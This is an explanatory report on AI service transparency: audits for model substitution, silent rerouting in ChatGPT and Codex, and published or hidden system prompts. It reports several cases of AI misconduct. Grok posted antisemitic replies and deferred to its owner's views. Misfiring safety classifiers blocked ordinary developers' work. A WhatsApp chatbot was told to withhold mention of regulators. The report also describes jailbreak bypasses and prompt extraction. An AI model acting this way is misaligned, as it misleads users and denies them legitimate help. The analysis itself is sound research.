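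5. The auditor works out how large a distance could arise by luck. One way is to pool all the answers, deal them at random into two piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random deals give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and one answer from each at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the same model were behind both, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

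In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The altered models were either stored at lower precision, which makes them cheaper to run, or had a hidden watermark in their text. The test detected every complete swap between unrelated models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each of them one company's offering of one of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would alter the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper declares this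 conflict of interest.

### Resellers of closed models

Outsiders can't run a closed model's weights, but they can audit resellers by using the developer's own API as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

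Their main tool was a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

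To check the tools' accuracy, the team built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. False alarms at these rates are unlikely to explain all eleven failures.

The identity of the substitutes is less certain. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but the score on a hard mathematics test fell by only about 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap should cause a much larger drop. The fingerprint match may be wrong, or the services may have mixed several models. Some of the eleven failures also don't look like fraud for profit. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, a more capable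 model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services, but on questions from the US medical licensing exam it scored about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The Gemini result would matter most to the nurse from the earlier example, because a nurse using one of these resellers could have been told the correct model name and still received far worse answers.

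### How audits fail

A dishonest provider can evade these tests. Cai and colleagues had a simulated provider send only 20% of requests to a lower-precision copy of a large Llama model, and the test did no better than chance. A provider can also learn to recognise an auditor's questions and send those to the real model. Trained text classifiers were only about 50% accurate at spotting lower-precision copies, although the same approach had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time.

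Audits have become much cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send a service 250 requests that repeat five trivial tasks, such as choosing from a set of numbers. Models choose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern helps identify which model is answering. In tests on 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, the method caught most full substitutions. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. At that price an auditor could test a service every day, which makes occasional cheating riskier. But a company could presumably recognise such odd questions. A hidden system prompt or a changed setting can also make an honest service fail, so a failed audit is a good reason to question the company but a poor basis for accusing it of fraud.

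Even a successful audit can't establish anything for certain about the one answer on the nurse's screen. *DiFR* (2025) explains that these tests check whether a service's outputs are statistically consistent with a reference, without fixing the random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices.

Secure hardware that can verify which weights are loaded provides stronger evidence, and it doesn't have to be slow. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on it with 64 simultaneous requests, total throughput fell by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to use the hardware, and users have to trust the chip maker.

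Cursor currently offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare it with. An auditor could detect a change by comparing today's Composer with last month's, but could not tell which version Cursor had described.

### Names that move

A fair audit also requires a name that always refers to the same version. Some API names are *snapshots*, which refer to one fixed version and usually include a date, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Others, such as DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", are *moving names*, which the company can point at a new version at any time. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues found that one reseller's "deepseek-chat" matched a DeepSeek version from March 2025. They counted this as a failure, but the reseller may have been serving an older release that once had the same name.

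Composer changes even more often. Cursor says it trains the model on real users' interactions and releases improved checkpoints, or saved versions, several times a day, so two researchers who test "Composer 2.5" on the same afternoon may be testing different weights. The identifier that Fynn intercepted was a much better version name than the one on the product because it gave the base model, the training method and what looks like a date, March 17. Cursor could attach a similar label to every answer without revealing anything a competitor could use.

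Until companies do this, researchers have to keep their own records. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to publish the exact address they used, the claimed version, the date of access and the price tier, and to keep the raw answers. They also recommend repeating identity checks during a study, since a service can change models halfway through. A snapshot fixes only the model, so the prompts, filters and routing around it can still change.

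### Asking the model itself

Asking a model which model it is gives only weak evidence, because the model cannot see the files it runs from. Its answer comes from its training or its system prompt, and its training data may contain a lot of text about, or written by, more famous models. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already distinguished several forms of this error, including giving the wrong name and crediting the wrong creator. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves under adversarial questioning mostly claimed to be from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

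An operator can also dictate how a model identifies itself. When Cai and colleagues put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the system prompt of three other models, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable. Even without that prompt, the models gave only a family name and a developer. When asked about their size or precision, which a customer worried about a cheap substitute would want to know, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. So if Composer had identified itself as Kimi to a user in March, that would have been only a hint worth investigating.

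Asking works better for finding out whether one is talking to an AI at all. The EU's AI Act and a California law on bots require some services to disclose this. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should always admit to being an AI when a user asks directly, even during role-play. In tests covering 7,000 text and 42,000 voice cases, models often admitted it under ordinary instructions, much less often when playing a character, and almost never when the system prompt told them to hide it.

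Training could plausibly improve those results, because "I am an AI" is true of every language model and stays true after any update. But a version number can change several times a day, and the model cannot detect the change. The software that runs the service can identify the version it has loaded, so it should display the name in a label next to the answer.

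## How ChatGPT and Codex switched users between models

A service misleads users if it sends their next message to a different model without changing the model name it displays. OpenAI switched users to different models without clear notice in ChatGPT in September 2025 and in its coding assistant Codex in February 2026. Both times, it gave safety as the reason, and users had to investigate to find out what had happened.

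### Why services route, and how a router decides

Most routing saves money. A small model can handle many requests as well as a large one at a fraction of the cost, so companies reserve the large model for hard requests. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, reviews research on how to do this. In a *cascade*, the service typically tries a cheap model, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model only if the answer looks poor. A *learned router* chooses before any model has answered. One research system, RouteLLM, learned from records of which model's answers people preferred. In simplified form, such a router follows this rule:

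*use the strong model if the estimated chance that its answer would be better is above a threshold*

Suppose the threshold is 30%. The router estimates the chance at 5% for a request to translate a short sentence and sends it to the small model. It estimates the chance at 60% for a request to find a bug in a program and sends that to the strong model. If the company raises the threshold to 70%, both requests go to the small model. This lowers the company's costs and may lower the quality of the answers, even though neither model has changed.

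Amazon and Microsoft both sell similar routers, and Microsoft lets the customer choose whether to favour cost, quality or a balance of the two. It is unclear how well they work. Schmalbach cites a 2026 benchmark in which several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

Companies also route users to other models to ration computing capacity. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Plus and Go subscribers could send GPT-5.5 160 messages every three hours before a "mini" model replaced it. OpenAI's help centre described the practice, but the screen still showed "GPT-5.5" after the switch. In this report's terms, OpenAI made a policy disclosure but gave no event notice. Vaughan also cites a website with more than 1,000 complaints about falling quality. These complaints are weak evidence of routing, because answers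 from a single model also vary.

OpenAI is more open with businesses. It can move a company that pays for priority processing through the API to standard service if the company's traffic grows too quickly. Schmalbach notes that the API response then shows which tier OpenAI used, and that OpenAI charges the lower price.

Outages are another reason for switching users between models. On July 20, 2026, errors at a supplier disrupted GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub's assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) announced on its public status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic, but did not say where. A developer who read the notice would know that a switch was possible, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

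In safety routing, a classifier produces a score, and the threshold for switching models depends on how much risk the company will accept. The company may have a good reason to stop users from overriding a safety switch, but it rarely has one when it switches models only to save money. It needs a separate reason for not telling users about the switch.

### ChatGPT's safety router

Many ChatGPT users had grown attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner, and some of them were vulnerable. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model. The Decoder reported that the company described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

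Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending individual messages to a different model from the one they had chosen. Some identified it as "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder described tests by a user named Lex, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Users also found signs of another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to receive potentially illegal requests. Others confirmed similar results, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often the switches happened across all users.

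Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router worked message by message, switched models only temporarily, and might choose a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

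Turley's description covers far more conversations than "acute distress" does. A person can write about a divorce or a dead pet without being in danger, and a user who had read the September 2 announcement would not have expected ChatGPT to switch models in those conversations. The policy OpenAI disclosed was apparently narrower than the one it later tested.

Naming the model on request is also a poor substitute for a notice, because users first have to suspect a switch. The router handles the request as a separate message, so the reply may name the model answering now rather than the one that wrote the suspicious answer. Suppose the nurse writes that she is frightened she has given a patient too much of the painkiller. The router might choose a model for its comforting tone because she sounds afraid, although she needs correct arithmetic. If the model's name appeared under each answer, she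 could see that the model had changed and check the dose elsewhere.

OpenAI had a serious reason to intervene, because its spring 2025 update of GPT-4o, since withdrawn, had made the model affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, agreed that OpenAI had a responsibility to vulnerable users, particularly young ones. But many of the people complaining, one of whom called the model menu "UI theater", were adults who paid for a choice of models and could not turn the router off.

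I think the safety reason justifies switching users between models much better than it justifies not telling them. Showing only the model's name would disclose the switch without giving the reason for it. This would avoid a banner announcing that a classifier has found the user unstable, which OpenAI could argue a person in crisis should not see. People could use the name to help them evade the router, but a person in distress is not usually trying to evade a filter systematically.

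OpenAI does not appear to have added an automatic notice for emotional routing since then. Part of the dispute ended in February 2026, when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Vaughan's account of the "mini" model in June suggests that subscribers still couldn't rely on the model name shown on the screen.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

Codex reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI gave it a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its internal risk policy. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. The blogger Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes OpenAI as saying it wasn't certain the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

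OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, but many requests are ambiguous because a developer repairing a program and a thief planning to break into it both want to find its weaknesses. OpenAI therefore added monitors. According to Zvi, they picked out cybersecurity questions and then judged whether they were safe to answer. OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety* explains that high-risk requests went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

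OpenAI's launch-day announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), was vaguer. It warned developers doing security work that the safeguards might affect them, but did not mention a change of model.

On February 12, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower in the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a completed response. The log, which appears in the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), is much stronger evidence than an impression of lower quality, because OpenAI's own service supplied the model name. The subscriber later reported that the switch had happened again, even after an identity check.

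Many of the people the monitors flagged were doing ordinary work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) found dozens of their reports on Codex's public bug tracker. One developer was reorganising the user interface of their own program, and another was entering a machine-learning competition. Code that handles logins or browser cookies was a common trigger. The error rate can't be calculated from these reports, because people the classifier flags correctly have little reason to file them.

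OpenAI has not published a rate either, saying only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That is a poor guide to how many people were affected, because OpenAI mostly ran its checks on accounts at the time, not single requests. Vaughan explains that after repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything a user sent. A tiny share of total traffic could therefore be all the traffic of a few dozen people or of several thousand. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, which should reduce the harm from each mistake.

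Unannounced rerouting can also distort research. Anyone measuring how well GPT-5.3-Codex can hack has to send it the requests most likely to set off the monitors. If GPT-5.2 answers some of them and the researcher doesn't check the logs, the published score will probably understate what the newer model can do. A regulator who relied on that score would be misled about the hacking ability that led OpenAI to add the safeguard.

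### Notices and identity checks

OpenAI added notices after the complaints began. According to the company's documentation, a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message when a request was rerouted, and the other versions would follow within days. Vaughan reports that by late April users saw a banner that mentioned "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses. The banner didn't mention a change of model, so a developer could expect the same model to take longer. Developers who knew where to look could still find the change in the model field of the logs.

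OpenAI also offered users a way to regain access to the stronger model. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme, individuals could verify their identity on a website, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Security researchers who needed even fewer restrictions could apply for an invitation. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one customer who paid $2,400 a year objected to having to provide government identification and a selfie video. The objection seems fair from someone the classifier flagged by mistake, who had to hand over personal data to recover a service they were already paying for. But an identity check lets OpenAI give real defenders stronger tools without giving them to everyone.

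In May, OpenAI extended the programme to GPT-5.5 and said that approved defenders would meet fewer refusals for tasks such as analysing malware, but that it would still block password theft. By June 2, OpenAI had withdrawn the original two models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and KenkoGeek (2026) was asking on the company's forum for GPT-5.3-Codex to be restored.

OpenAI handles the same problem differently in its API. When its systems cut off a customer's access over suspicious activity, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The customer's program stops, but the customer knows why and can appeal. Rerouting lets work continue, but a developer may blame their own instructions for a weaker model's mistakes. Rerouting with a clear notice would combine the advantages of both. Anthropic announced that kind of fallback for Fable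 5 in June.

Better notices don't fix an inaccurate classifier. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relays a 404 Media report that some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse" in autumn 2026. One had been reverse engineering Samsung television software. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix.

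### The route receipt

A Codex user had to use a debugging log to find a model's name. In May 2026, Schmalbach, an independent researcher, proposed a simpler solution in which each answer would come with a *route receipt*, a short record of how the service handled that request.

The proposed format has ten required fields. Four identify the record: the format version, a receipt number, a request number and the time. Five describe the route: whether the model's name refers to a fixed version, whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety measure intervened, what kind of region processed the request, and whether the answer was complete. The last lists anything the company has withheld, with a reason such as privacy, security or trade secrecy.

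Schmalbach's proposed receipt would leave out the model's private reasoning, the router's scoring formula, the thresholds of safety filters and the layout of the company's computers. Disclosure would also be tiered. An ordinary user might see "fallback used", a developer would see the model's name and a broad reason, and an auditor would get the fullest version, including the reasons for withholding the rest.

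The February 12 log contains enough information to fill in most of a receipt. The version below assumes that the cybersecurity monitors caused the switch, which the log does not prove.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | route-receipt.v0.1 | Schmalbach's format |
| Receipt and request numbers | example-1, example-2 | Invented |
| Time served | 2026-02-12, 20:41:12 UTC | Log |
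| Requested model (optional) | gpt-5.3-codex | User's account |
| Model that answered (optional) | gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 | Log |
| Type of model name | Unknown | The requested name has no date |
| Fallback | Occurred; reason: policy | Assumed cause |
| Safety | Intervened; category: cybersecurity; visible action: none | Assumed cause; user reported a silent switch |
| Region | Unknown | Not in the posted log |
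| Completion | Complete | Log |
| Withheld | Exact safety category; reason: safety; visible to auditors | Invented |

Filling in the receipt exposes two weaknesses. The names of the requested model and the model that answered are both optional, so OpenAI could issue a valid receipt that omits the one fact the Codex user was looking for. The format also has a fixed list of visible safety actions, which includes "blocked", "rewritten" and "refused" but not "rerouted". Both weaknesses would be easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had yet tried the format on many real cases. Schmalbach illustrates it with a fictional legal-software company.

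Much of the necessary information already exists. Schmalbach examined the public documentation of eight platforms as of April 29, 2026: the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Gemini, Microsoft Foundry, the model marketplace OpenRouter, and two open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. Most documented part of a receipt. For example, Bedrock returns the model chosen by its prompt router, and OpenRouter returns the name of a fallback model. None documented a portable record, which customers could keep with each answer and take elsewhere.

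The survey covers documentation only, so it can't show how often any platform reroutes requests. It also leaves out ChatGPT and the Codex app, the consumer products where people complained most.

### Whether a receipt is true

Under the current proposal, the company that routes the request also writes the receipt, and nobody outside the company checks it. The format has no dedicated field for a digital signature. A signature would let a customer prove that OpenAI had issued a particular receipt, and would stop OpenAI from quietly changing it later. It would not prove that the receipt was accurate, because a company can sign a false one.

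Outsiders could run a statistical audit like the one Gao and colleagues ran on services that host Llama, but it can miss a substitution that affects only a fifth of requests, and safety rerouting is supposed to be much rarer. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could do better by drawing receipts at random and matching them against the server logs. The auditor could also count the receipts marked as safety fallbacks, a figure the company has not published.

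Receipts would probably help even if no one verified them. The model field in Codex's log appears to have been accurate even though the product didn't warn the user, perhaps because OpenAI's engineers need accurate logs to find faults. A receipt would also make deception riskier, because a company can call an unmentioned switch an oversight but would have a harder time explaining a false model name on a record it had issued to a customer.

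### Whether a receipt helps attackers

Like any event notice, the safety field could help an attacker work out what does and doesn't trigger a filter. Schmalbach recognises this risk and suggests disclosing only broad categories, but leaves the details to future work.

For Codex, receipts seem to give attackers little extra help. An attacker could already read the model field in the log, and the February user first noticed the switch from the change in speed. Vaughan publishes advice on rewording requests so that the classifier recognises a defensive purpose, and attackers can follow that advice too. Zvi reports that AISI's testers, working without receipts, found a reusable method of bypassing the safeguards in ten hours. Given 200 attempts, it had a success rate of 77.8% on a set of forbidden hacking requests. Receipts might have saved the testers some time, but OpenAI can limit that advantage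 by restricting an account after repeated flags, as it already does.

The danger is greater when a classifier flags a request for later review without changing the answer. An attacker normally can't see such a flag, so reporting it immediately would reveal something new. The company would have to hide the field for these flags on every user's receipt and show it only to auditors. If it hid the field only on flagged requests, the attacker would soon learn what "redacted" meant.

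It could still show the name of the model that answered. The nurse and the Codex developer need this information most, and showing it would not reveal a flag that left the model unchanged.

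## Publishing system prompts: Grok, Claude and Meta's WhatsApp assistant

A system prompt contains the operator's instructions to the model, which a user can't learn just from knowing which model answered. Operators write it in ordinary language, so anyone who reads it can form an opinion of it, which isn't true of a model's weights. They can also rewrite it in minutes, so a published copy can go out of date quickly.

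xAI and Anthropic have both published prompts, with different results. Meta never meant the public to see the instructions it wrote for WhatsApp's support chatbot.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, X users found a new line in its prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the line once people complained. Users could find it because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin said that people should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do.

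On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's record. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company promised stricter internal review and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish all of Grok's prompts on GitHub. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the public would be able to comment on every change.

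Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Publication worked as intended at first, because outsiders could read both instructions, and by the morning of July 8 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had reported complaints about them in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. But readers of a public prompt can't stop a company from using it. Grok went on to post antisemitic comments and invoke Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

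xAI then gave an explanation that made its public record look much less useful. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to other code had accidentally brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison had initially suspected the two instructions from the July 4 weekend. If xAI's account is right, the published prompt led outside readers to the wrong lines.

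The February users had better evidence in one respect, because they were apparently reading the prompt Grok was running. The GitHub version was a copy, so its accuracy depended on xAI's procedure for updating it.

Even a complete prompt might not have explained Grok's behaviour. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small edit to the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism. On that view, the prompt set off the July posts, but the underlying fault was in the model or its other safeguards. The Decoder found earlier signs of controls outside the prompt. In its tests in April 2025, Grok still avoided repeating its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had already removed the February instruction. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about those other controls too.

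Grok 4, which xAI released that July, often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, though no published instruction told it to. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with its maker. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and said it was also working on the underlying model.

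### Claude's prompt archive

Anthropic published the prompt for Claude 3 once, in March 2024. Since August 2024 it has regularly published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, and has promised to log changes to them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reported this in a July 2025 comparison of AI companies.

The archive shows changes that users would otherwise have to guess at. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic told Claude in a new passage that it needn't apologise to users who are needlessly rude to it. Neumann and colleagues found a more consequential change in Anthropic's rules for fiction, which went within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting all graphic treatments of them. A novelist whose scene Claude refused could have learned from the archive that the rule had changed,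 and stopped rewording the request.

The published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which explain how to use functions such as web search. These descriptions can affect an answer as much as the rest of the prompt does. If the nurse from the earlier example asks about a painkiller, the tool descriptions may influence whether Claude looks up a current source or answers from memory.

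The archive also doesn't cover the API, where business customers write their own prompts. It doesn't seem to cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, either, since Willison had to intercept that product's traffic to read its instructions.

### WhatsApp's hidden notes

On October 8, 2026, Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data from online services, found text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them.

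WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app on their main phone. For users who had lost the phone or the number, a hidden note instructed the chatbot to explain that WhatsApp would delete an inactive account after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. The note also said: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, a second note barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user brought them up.

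WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe discloses more. *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the policy informs users of their right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. It wanted its chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". By October 18 it had removed all 102 blocks.

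That reply is a fair defence of most of the second note, since a chatbot that speculates about legal liability could mislead people badly. It works poorly for the first note, because telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp already does it in the privacy policy. The bug also doesn't explain why WhatsApp wrote the notes, only how outsiders saw them.

Nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions, because Redact read them but not the chatbot's answers. Redact also has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data. The wording is not in much doubt, though, because the Internet Archive saved one of the pages before and after the removal. Most of the 102 notes were routine, and some protected users, such as one forbidding the chatbot to suggest entering a false age.

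WhatsApp had attached the notes to help pages that the chatbot apparently consulted, so they weren't strictly a system prompt. WhatsApp could have published the chatbot's full system prompt without including them. A disclosure rule would therefore need to cover standing instructions wherever the operator stores them.

### Which companies publish

The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025 and added an eighth, Alibaba, in November. Both times, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main chat products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal a chatbot's prompt, because each company that hosts the model chooses its own. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights but not its chatbot's prompt.

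In 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI's repository still existed, but in September 2026 the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no updates to it since November 18, 2025. xAI had updated several of its other repositories in that time. The published prompts are probably out of date, because *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, lists prompts for a newer model, Grok 4.2.

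Coding tools are an exception, because some companies publish the tool's source code, which includes the prompts. Mistral, a French developer, did this with its Vibe assistant. OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's prompt private, but outsiders can read the instructions for Codex. Willison quotes an instruction that GPT-5.5 never talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless clearly relevant.

### What users asked for

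The best evidence on what users want comes from the survey by Neumann and colleagues. They collected 1,309 prompts, most of them from customised versions of ChatGPT that people had built for a single purpose and only 32 from official sources. Working partly by hand and partly with a language model, they sorted the contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style and safety rules. They then showed participants real examples and asked about benefits, risks and preferences.

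The participants were English speakers who rated their knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average. Only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed, so the sample was probably better informed than the general public.

Of all participants, 68% definitely wanted transparency and 21% said it depended on the situation. Some in the second group mentioned medical, legal or financial advice, or cases where the AI had refused an innocent request.

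People most often chose to see the complete prompt in the settings menu (47%) but a summary at the start of a new chat (39%). When asked to choose topics, they picked safety and legal compliance or the quality of answers far more often than technical operation. A company could satisfy most of these preferences with a short summary in the chat window and a link to the full text.

Far fewer people wanted to write the prompt themselves. Although 79% wanted some influence over it, only 8% wanted unrestricted editing.

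Participants had just read about system prompts in the survey, which may have made them more curious, so the study is not a reliable measure of how many people would open a prompt page. It is more useful for showing what worries people. One participant feared that companies would manipulate an AI to give "answers that would benefit the companies", and WhatsApp's note about regulators could have had a similar effect.

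### Trade secrets, manipulation and leaks

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest when the prompt is most of the product. In July 2025, OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT, which guides students towards an answer instead of simply giving it. OpenAI said the mode ran on custom instructions written with teachers and education experts. A competitor with the text could have copied much of that work. But OpenAI didn't seem to be trying hard to protect it. Willison got what looked like the complete prompt by asking ChatGPT for it, and several different requests produced the same result.

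Anthropic has published its app prompts for more than two years, which suggests that it doesn't consider the commercial cost very high. Publishing is easier for Anthropic than for a small company that pays to use someone else's model and has little to sell besides a good prompt.

Publication can also help people manipulate a system. In the survey, 57% of participants considered misuse a valid concern. Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions to approve refunds below $50 without asking staff. Anyone who reads the prompt would know to ask for $49. The shop would do better to enforce the limit in its payment software, because a customer might extract the prompt anyway. If it can't, it could remove the figure from the published version and note the omission there.

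Leaks are a poor substitute for publication, though critics of secrecy reply that prompts leak anyway. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this as a sign that xAI had become more secretive, then learned that a display fault might have caused the apparent refusal. Someone did get Grok 4 Heavy to print a prompt, but the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it. xAI could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing the prompt.

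xAI's own website exposed other instructions by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts for characters that included a therapist, a doctor and a conspiracy theorist with orders to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's November list of what xAI had published mentions none of these characters. People talking to the "doctor" would have had good reason to want its instructions.

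### Prompts that business customers write

If a hospital builds a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer, the hospital and the developer can each disclose only the instructions they know about.

The hospital may not know everything the model receives. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's API without including the date, and the model still gave the correct date, so OpenAI must have been adding text to the request. Another user extracted what appeared to be the full added text, which included a default setting for answer length. Willison couldn't confirm that text, but he found that the model still received the date when he supplied his own prompt.

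xAI's repository included the text the company added to API requests. Developers have little reason to hide such text from paying customers, who need it to test their own products.

It is up to the hospital to disclose its part of the prompt, which users may need more than the developer's part. Chan makes a similar point about published descriptions of intended behaviour in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI. A developer with millions of varied users is unlikely to specify how a chatbot should handle certain legal questions, while a company that builds a legal product has the expertise and the incentive to do so.

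Requiring every small business to publish its full prompt would probably be excessive. In most cases, a summary of the chatbot's purpose and the subjects it won't discuss would be enough. But users should be able to read, word for word, any instructions that steer people away from a legal right, a complaints procedure or a safety warning. Such a rule would cover WhatsApp's note about regulators, whichever company had trained the model.

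### Change logs and the live prompt

A single published copy of a prompt can't show what the operator changed. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits that xAI made to one of Grok's prompts within a week of the July failure. On July 9, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. On July 12, it added a similar permission. On July 15, it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity and added the instruction to form views independently. If one researcher tested Grok's political answers on July 10 and another tested them on July 13, their results could have differed because of the July 12 edit alone, and they would have needed a dated log to find out why.

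Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies also record the reason for each change and who approved it. The format in which prompts are published also affects how easily readers can compare versions. Anthropic publishes its prompts on one long web page, so Willison had an AI tool split the page into dated files before he compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

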